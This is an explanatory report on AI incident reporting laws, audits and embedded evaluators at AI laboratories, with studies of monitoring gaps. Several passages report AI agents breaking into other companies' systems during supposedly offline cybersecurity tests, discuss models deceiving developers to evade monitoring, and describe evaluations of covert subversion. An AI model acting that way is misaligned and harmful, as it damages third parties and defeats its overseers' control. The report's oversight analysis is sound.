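The European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready, and member states were late in setting up supervisory authorities. Lawmakers thought starting on time would have raised costs too much. The law firm Cooley adds that companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

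This is a good argument for postponing rules on accuracy or data quality, which are hard to follow without a standard. It is a weaker argument for postponing incident reporting, since a company can report a death without a technical standard. The missing authorities are a better reason, because a company needs somebody to report to.

Europe's data protection authorities, in a joint opinion of January 2026, raised concerns about postponing the core high-risk rules while the technology was changing so fast. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society organisations had called the wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. The amendments also prolong the delay for some systems, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes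 on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, and its provider would have a reason to put off a useful redesign. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the benefits office's fraud score, must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

In practice, providers of high-risk systems probably owe no reports under Article 73 until December 2027, although Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2, 2026. The amendments did not postpone the chapter containing these articles, but they did postpone the chapter containing the rules that define a high-risk system. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole Act, including these two articles.

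### Reports about the most powerful models

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty began in August 2025, and the office gained its enforcement powers a year later. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

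| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National authority, or the AI Office if the provider also made the underlying general-purpose model (with exceptions) | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay |
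| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident, as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

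New York adopted California's definition but gives companies three days to report an incident instead of 15. That is little time to find a cause, but it should be enough to report that an incident happened.

Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. Two require death or injury, one after unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the other after a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. Under the fourth, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

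The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these definitions. OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In California, only the fourth clause could therefore apply. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and whether a cybersecurity test counts as one designed to provoke such behaviour.

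OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. For example, an agent that escapes from its test but is caught before it damages anything might not be reportable, because the EU definition requires harm. OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

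By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026); lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act reaches. The Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what has changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the Commission has to ask how many incidents there were, it evidently doesn't have a full set of reports. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

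### Medical devices and automated cars

Medical device reporting is an older example of such duties. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or five working days if the event calls for urgent action. Hospitals have ten working days. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, so the reports include some near misses.

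Companies often report late. In a 2025 study in *The BMJ*, Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from September 2019 to December 2022. About 71% reached the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days. Another 4.5% took up to six months, 9.1% took longer, and most of the rest had missing or invalid dates. Nearly two thirds concerned malfunctions, which suggests that a duty to report near misses can produce a lot of data. The study could not count events that nobody reported. With AI, these may be a bigger problem than late reports, because a doctor who trusts software that misses a tumour has no reason to report anything until the tumour is found some other way.

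The EU AI Act leaves most incident reporting for AI medical devices to existing device law. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of these devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and they report injuries under the device rules.

Car companies have less excuse for missing a crash, because the vehicle can send crash data automatically. In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems, including those in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day until June 2025, when the agency extended the deadline to five days.

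In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met its reporting deadline, but its first reports to NHTSA left out the most important fact, the dragging. In 2024 the company paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. The omission makes the open letter's demand for verification look sensible.

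### Near misses

Laws that cover only actual harm do not capture near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but no widely adopted system does this for AI. In aviation, for example, American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence since 1976.

Near misses matter because they are usually much more common than harm. Suppose a fault in the fraud software appears 60 times a year across all the offices that use it, and staff catch it 59 times. A register that records only harm would get one report a year, but one that also includes near misses could get its first report within a week and might have five cases to compare after a month. Someone could then find the cause before anyone loses money.

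The definition of a reportable incident also determines what a company designs its monitoring to detect. If only harm is reportable, a clerk who catches an error before it causes harm has no form for reporting it, and the provider has no legal reason to create one.

The main objection to mandatory near-miss reports is their volume. Authorities may not have the staff to read them, and companies would have to decide what counts as a near miss, since a language model produces thousands of slightly wrong sentences a day. The 4.4 million device reports come to about 1.3 million a year, and reading each for ten minutes would take about 220,000 hours, or full-time work for some 130 people. Software could sort most of them, but a narrower duty might work better for AI. SB 53's deception clause names one dangerous event and requires a report whether or not anyone is hurt. Lawmakers could add others,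 such as an agent that gets out of its test environment or a wrong decision that staff reverse only at the last step.

Small harms raise a similar difficulty. Suppose 40 benefits offices use the same software and each wrongly stops 24 payments. No office would call its own errors large-scale, but together the offices have stopped 960 payments. Whether such a case is one incident or many is an unsolved problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. For reporting, it makes sense to count it once, under the shared cause, and to record the number of people affected. Only the provider can easily add up the figures, and it can do so only if the offices send them.

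Sidhu and colleagues find that the Commission asks about affected users in its reporting template, while the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, covers a wider range of people. In the benefits office the users are the investigators, so a careful official could report zero harmed users even if claimants were harmed. The Commission also asks for an incident's end date without defining it. This could be the day IT repaired the software or the day the last claimant got her money, which may be weeks apart.

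### What public databases collect

Public incident databases cover cases that no law requires a company to report, but they define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses its own definition of actual harm and finds cases by scanning news media. AIAAIC, an independent repository, includes events that could cause harm, provided they have become public. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also take submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database ranks contributors to encourage more submissions.

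These collections are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen. A company about to buy a hiring tool can look up how earlier ones went wrong, and public attention puts some pressure on providers. But the databases depend heavily on what journalists discover and editors print. They will include a chatbot that insults a celebrity but probably miss a scoring error that costs 24 people a week's income. The Dutch student-grant checks began in 2012 and journalists exposed them in 2023, so a database built on news could have shown nothing about them for eleven years.

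A rising incident count is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect more failures, more use of AI or more reporters covering the subject. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same case differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Totals by type of harm therefore cover only the labelled cases.

### Connecting use, incidents and effects

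Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should collect and connect more data from AI systems in use. The data would cover where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. For example, a government could compare what monitors find in models' written reasoning with long-term data on AI adoption and incidents in one sector.

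The best reason to do this is that incident counts mean little without figures on use. Suppose product A has 12 reported incidents in 100,000 decisions and product B has 30 in 10 million. B has more incidents, but A's rate is 40 times as high (12 per 100,000 decisions against 0.3). Neither an incident database nor an Article 73 report would show this difference. An authority with both incident counts and figures on use would know which product to inspect first.

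Usage figures are commercially sensitive, however, and a competitor could learn a lot from a monthly count of a product's decisions. Detailed logs are worse because they contain personal data. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after organisations had used pseudonyms or aggregated the data. A central store of incident reports would also be valuable to criminals, since some reports describe unfixed weaknesses. Companies may also write less candid reports if they expect them to be used in court. Reporting costs are hardest for small providers to bear, and these providers may have nobody to compile the figures.

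Most of these objections apply to detailed records, not to totals. A government could start by requiring each provider of a high-risk system to report each year how many decisions the system made, to the nearest order of magnitude, and how many incidents of each type occurred. Providers need these figures for their own monitoring, and competitors would learn little from a rounded number. Providers could be required to preserve conversations and case files, but to hand them over only when an authority investigates a particular incident.

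## Repeated and continuous audits

A provider that reports 12 incidents in 100,000 decisions may have miscounted them or left some out. An audit is a systematic check of whether a claim about a system is true or whether the system meets a standard, so it can test the provider's figure. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out that an audit only produces information, and somebody else has to use it.

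An audit needs a claim or standard, evidence, a judgement, an auditor with some independence, and someone who has to respond. Suppose the benefits office claims that its fraud score is wrong about as often for claimants with disabilities as for everyone else. An auditor draws a random sample of scored claims from each group, rechecks them and compares the error rates. She then judges whether any gap is real and whether it matters. The deputy director must answer her in writing within 30 days, because otherwise the office could file the report and change nothing.

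Monitoring produces signals but doesn't evaluate them. The dashboard alert shows that investigators have cleared more than 40% of flagged claims. An auditor can check whether 40% was a sensible limit, whether the head of claims acted on the last alert, and whether someone raised the limit the week before, none of which the alert shows.

### Internal, contracted and regulatory audits

| Auditor | Advantage | Weakness | What helps |
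|---|---|---|---|
| The office's own audit department | Knows the work and can open any file | The managers who bought the software may control its budget | It reports to the board, not to the head of claims |
| A firm that the office hires | Has specialist skills and fresh eyes | It wants next year's contract, and the client usually sets the scope | A fixed term and a right to publish |
| A regulator or public audit body | Can demand records and criticise in public | It has few staff and visits rarely | Legal powers, and a budget the office can't cut |

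An internal audit can be useful if the unit that does it has enough power and independence. The inspector general at Veterans Affairs, for example, is inside the department but independent of the people who chose the chat tools. When a product team checks its own product, Diakopoulos would call the result an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

The access an auditor needs depends on what she is auditing. She can measure error rates just by sending inputs and reading outputs. Having the model's weights helps her test whether further training would remove a chatbot's safeguards. To find out who knew about a fault, she needs approvals, emails and interviews. Ojewale and colleagues cite earlier work that, for this reason, separates audits of a company's governance, of a model and of an application. Finding no problems in the language model is weak evidence that the benefits office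 uses it properly, and the office's auditor may need access to two suppliers as well as to the office.

### What continuous auditing means

Accountants have discussed continuous auditing since the 1980s. An auditor uses software to check every invoice as it arrives instead of sampling last year's invoices. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) applies the idea to AI. It defines continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic support system for auditors that continuously and automatically checks whether an AI system is consistent with relevant norms and standards.

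They then assessed existing tools and frameworks against criteria from the accounting literature. Few were directly suitable, and many covered only one sector or one kind of problem. The researchers left open how well the approach would scale, how to divide the work between people and machines, and which institutions would run it.

Since then, researchers and companies have mostly built parts of such a system. The audit-trail library by Ojewale and colleagues can supply the evidence, and the newer sequential tests can track error rates. Neither specifies which standard to apply or who has to respond.

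### One cycle in the benefits office

Suppose the law requires the office to tell claimants "promptly" when it stops their payment. Software can't check "promptly", so the office's lawyers and the auditor agree on a rule that the mail system must record a notice within two working days of each stopped payment.

Every night, a program takes that day's stops from the payment system and looks for matching notices in the mail system. In one week it checks 200 stops and lists 12 exceptions. The auditor opens all 12. Seven claimants had asked for email, which the program doesn't check, so they got their notices on time and the program needs correcting. The other five have foreign addresses, and the mail system rejected their postcodes without raising an alert. She judges that this breaks the law, even though it affects only 2.5% of stops, because these people had no way of knowing that they could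 appeal.

After the IT department repairs the postcode field, the auditor can enter a test claimant with a foreign address and see whether a letter comes out. She should not close the case just because the next nightly list is empty, since with 40 stops a day there is about a 36% chance that none involves a foreign address (0.975^40 ≈ 0.363). She also searches for earlier stops with the same fault, because those claimants still need their notices.

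The list of exceptions can be incomplete if the audit leaves out relevant evidence. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached real outside systems. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration had connected some to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. That search covered the transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online. It missed another set that also had internet access and contained a fourth incident, from January.

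Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs such as public web addresses flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is the basic method of continuous auditing, although Anthropic ran it after the fact. Because Claude reviewed only the flagged transcripts, an auditor should ask how the company chose the records before asking what the search found.

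### What software can't check

The nightly program can confirm that the office sent a notice, but not that the claimant understood it. The office could use a readability score instead, but then somebody would probably shorten the sentences until the score was good. Asking 20 claimants what they thought the notice meant would be slower but much more informative.

Fairness checks can be only partly automated. Software can compare error rates between groups every night, but people have to decide which errors matter, which groups to compare and how large a gap is tolerable. Software also can't determine whether the office should be scoring poor people for fraud at all. Diakopoulos also cites work by Birhane and colleagues, who argue that some of AI's effects on society cannot be audited at all. Other effects become visible only after years.

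An annual audit is better suited to such questions, but it can easily miss a fault that comes and goes. If a supplier replaces its model every month and an auditor tests one version a year, even a perfect test has a one in 12 chance of catching a fault that affects a single version. A fault that persists until the audit finds it will have lasted six months on average. At the benefits office's March rate of 160 wrongly flagged claims a week, that would affect about 4,160 people, assuming nobody complained.

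The office needs both repeated and continuous audits, and it should tie some audits to changes instead of dates. A new model, form or group of users could trigger a fixed set of tests within a week. At the yearly audit, auditors could then check whether those tests are still the right ones.

METR, the non-profit evaluator that later reviewed OpenAI's breach, has taken a similar approach. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed four-week period, instead of testing a single model before its release. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The assessment was a pilot, and METR intends to repeat the exercise.

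### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from each group:

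impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Auditors calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 has to publish the number but does not have to change the tool under this law. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picked the right people.

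For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices from 13 (3.3%). The employers without reports didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". An employer whose tool does badly in an audit also has a reason to conclude that the law never covered the tool, much as some federal agencies concluded that their systems were not high-impact.

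The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city department responsible for enforcement. His office's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Because both reviews covered the same companies, the difference lies in how thoroughly the reviewers looked, but the sample is too small to estimate how many employers in the city comply.

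The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls never reached the right department. Better call handling would help, but complaints would still be a poor basis for enforcing this law, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software rejected her and is even less likely to know how it treated other applicants. The city could have required employers to register their tools, including those they consider exempt, which would at least have given inspectors a list to sample from.

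### Assessors inside AI laboratories

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development and promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic was the first to provide this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish.

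OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with an agreed scope. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, and its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, although the work may still be useful.

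The terms for the other two are more detailed. They come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), statements by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
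| Question | How large are the risks from Anthropic's models? | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour? |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
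| Publication | No veto; some redactions | Two reports; redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |

Transluce says that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme as a whole falls short of what Sam Altman promised on September 12.

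Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish what it finds there. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on such a model, so the public might never read Transluce's findings about the next such model. But the unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

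Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo has to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The restriction has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of information an assessor goes inside the company to get. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

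### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating for the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The post also notes that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks for eleven months.

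Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from separate claims that a reviewer can test. These include the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably stop some of the possible harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

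The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

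The reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but did not accept much of its argument. Their approval relied on the models' limited capability, so it does not extend to more capable models. This matters for the next report because the argument from limited capability weakens as models improve, and Anthropic will need the claims that the reviewers found unconvincing.

METR's doubts were milder a year earlier. METR (2025) reviewed a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and also agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the model could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. It also recommended better tracking of incidents.

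On November 5, METR published two assessments, made with fuller access, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

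METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that the redactions mattered and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which is far better than deleting evidence silently. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and ambiguous evidence is what readers would most want to see. METR had much better evidence in November than the limited set it had in October, but outsiders could no longer read everything it had to say about that evidence and had to take more on trust.

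### Dependence and access

Critics object that assessors can't be a check on a company they depend on for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

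Payment from the company being evaluated is a further worry, though not in METR's case. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, only access and free use of the models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damaging report on a leading supplier could be awkward for that part of its business.

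One argument for giving auditors access is that outsiders see very little without it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't establish whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses, or how staff respond to alerts. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells its services as an embedded evaluator, but the events of 2026 support it. METR and Redwood Research discovered the gap in OpenAI's monitoring coverage during an on-site review.

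Anthropic's fourth incident is even better evidence. The company found the missing transcripts while assembling files for METR, so the discovery didn't depend on any analysis by METR. METR's request led Anthropic to look at records that its own search had left out, and a request from a friendly outsider can do that about as well as one from a hostile outsider.

Gyges is more convincing about staffing and authority. If six people spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged, they would need about 14 years. They therefore have to rely on software to choose what they read, and perhaps on the company's own models. The comparison with bank examiners also fails on the most important point, because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. An assessor who expects to negotiate next year's access has a reason to soften this year's wording, even if nobody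 asks her to. A law that guaranteed access, or a common fund that chose the assessors, would remove much of that pressure while still letting them see the company from inside.

Making evaluators independent would not settle what they should measure. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She is right that this differs from financial auditing. Apollo's approach is for developers to state their safety claims and for evaluators to try to disprove them. OpenAI has agreed to something close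 to this for Apollo's pilot, where one of the claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute that claim, although finding none would not prove it.

The duty to respond to findings is the least developed part of these audit arrangements. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Transluce's published terms specify who settles disputes over access or redactions, but don't require OpenAI to do anything about a finding. OpenAI could promise to answer each finding in writing by a fixed date, as the Under Secretary for Health had to do for a set of chat tools.

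## How common the gaps are and why they persist

Because the inspectors at Veterans Affairs had the authority to ask, they found out that nobody could pick out AI-written notes. Most organisations never get such an inspection, so estimates of how many lack monitoring come from news reports about failures, self-reported surveys and published studies. The estimates differ greatly between these sources.

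### A count of 480 public failures

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The researchers started with the database's 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned AI systems in use, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. Software then searched the news reports and the database's own fields for signs of practices such as monitoring, incident reporting and human oversight. Words like "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system.

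| What the software looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of the kind that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A formal report of a serious incident, as in Article 73 | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents serious enough to need one |
| Continuous monitoring, as in NIST's voluntary framework | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | Evidence in 57.5% |
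| A data protection impact assessment, as in the EU's privacy law, the GDPR | Evidence in 0.4% |

Organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. The software classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues call this their most consequential finding and advise organisations to start with internal monitoring.

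They also caution that the group of 24 is small, that organisations which monitor may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses problems that organisations find and fix quietly.

The figure for recalls and suspensions is probably the most reliable, because companies can't easily hide withdrawing a product and journalists like to report it. Most of these withdrawals came only after harm and outside pressure.

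### What the 77.1% measures

The 77.1% measures how often the software found no evidence of monitoring in public accounts, so the share of organisations that had no monitoring is probably lower. A news story about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice will usually quote the victim and the company's apology, but it will seldom mention whether engineers regularly reviewed the error rate. The software could also make the opposite error and count a spokesperson's promise to "monitor the situation" as evidence. Mumtaz and colleagues leave a comparison of the software's coding with experts' judgement to future research.

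The study wrongly describes the 77.1% as "non-compliance". Article 72 did not yet apply when the study was finished, and it covers only high-risk systems, whereas the 77.1% is a share of all 480 incidents. None of these companies broke Article 72, but comparing their past conduct with it is a reasonable way to estimate how much companies will have to change.

The 99.6% of incidents without a data protection assessment also seems to include 261 in which the GDPR did not require one. By the researchers' count, the GDPR applied to only 219 of the 480 incidents. But the 0.4% with an assessment matches two cases out of 480, whereas one case out of 219 would round to 0.5%.

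The low share of internal detections depends heavily on which failures become public. Suppose companies find 100 faults themselves and one of them reaches the press, while outsiders find 19 and publicise them all. A public database would then show that companies detected 5% of the faults, although they detected 84% (100 / 119). In Microsoft's internal records, by contrast, automated monitors reported most of the generative AI incidents.

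Part of the contrast between 87.5% and 5.3% also comes from the method. The software classified whether an organisation had monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident that internal monitoring detected was likely to count as monitored. The contrast is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this coding rule would produce some contrast even if nothing else distinguished the two groups.

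The counts are 21 of 24 incidents in one group and about 24 of 456 in the other. The gap is much smaller (95.8% against 58.1%) for the NIST framework scores, which combine several practices and seem to depend less on how the incident came to light.

### Labels that don't match NIST's framework

Mumtaz and colleagues also score the incidents against five categories of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Their descriptions of the categories differ from those in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

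| Category | Description in the study | Description by NIST |
|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1 | Ongoing monitoring | Ranking risks by priority and responding to them |
| MANAGE 2 | Response to risks | Strategies to increase benefits and reduce harm, including ways to deactivate a system |
| MANAGE 3 | Communication and transparency | Risks and benefits from third parties, such as suppliers |
| MANAGE 4 | Decommissioning | Plans for response, recovery and communication, including monitoring plans for systems in use |
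| GOVERN 4 | Accountability structures | A culture that considers and communicates risk |

The framework itself places accountability structures under GOVERN 2 and monitoring plans under MANAGE 4. The study's incidents scored best in MANAGE 4 because the software counted recalls and suspensions there. A company that withdrew its chatbot after a scandal would therefore score well in that category even if it had no monitoring plan. The study also doesn't measure how well companies monitor their suppliers, because the software checked for public disclosure under MANAGE 3 instead.

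The underlying counts may still be useful, but not as rates of agreement with the framework. The framework is also voluntary, and NIST stresses that the actions it lists are not a checklist.

### What hospitals say about themselves

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used a survey that 2,253 US hospitals (51%) answered between April and September 2024. Of these, 1,587 used predictive AI within their electronic health records. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, including 58% that said they did so for all or most. Another 18% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that said they did no monitoring.

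The "don't know" answers are worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the sepsis model, they may not hear about its alerts either.

The survey probably overstates how common monitoring is. Hospitals described their own conduct, and nobody inspected their records. Chang and colleagues corrected for differences in size, ownership and region between hospitals that answered and those that didn't, but careful hospitals may also be more willing to answer.

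The question was also broad. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that respondents estimated what proportion of their hospital's models had been evaluated on its own data through monitoring after launch, so a hospital that checked a model once, a month after launch, could give the same answer as one that checks every night.

Published figures on hospital AI also seem to conflict. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models in 2024. That matches the federal figure for hospitals that monitored "all or most" of their models, so it seems to leave out those that monitored only some.

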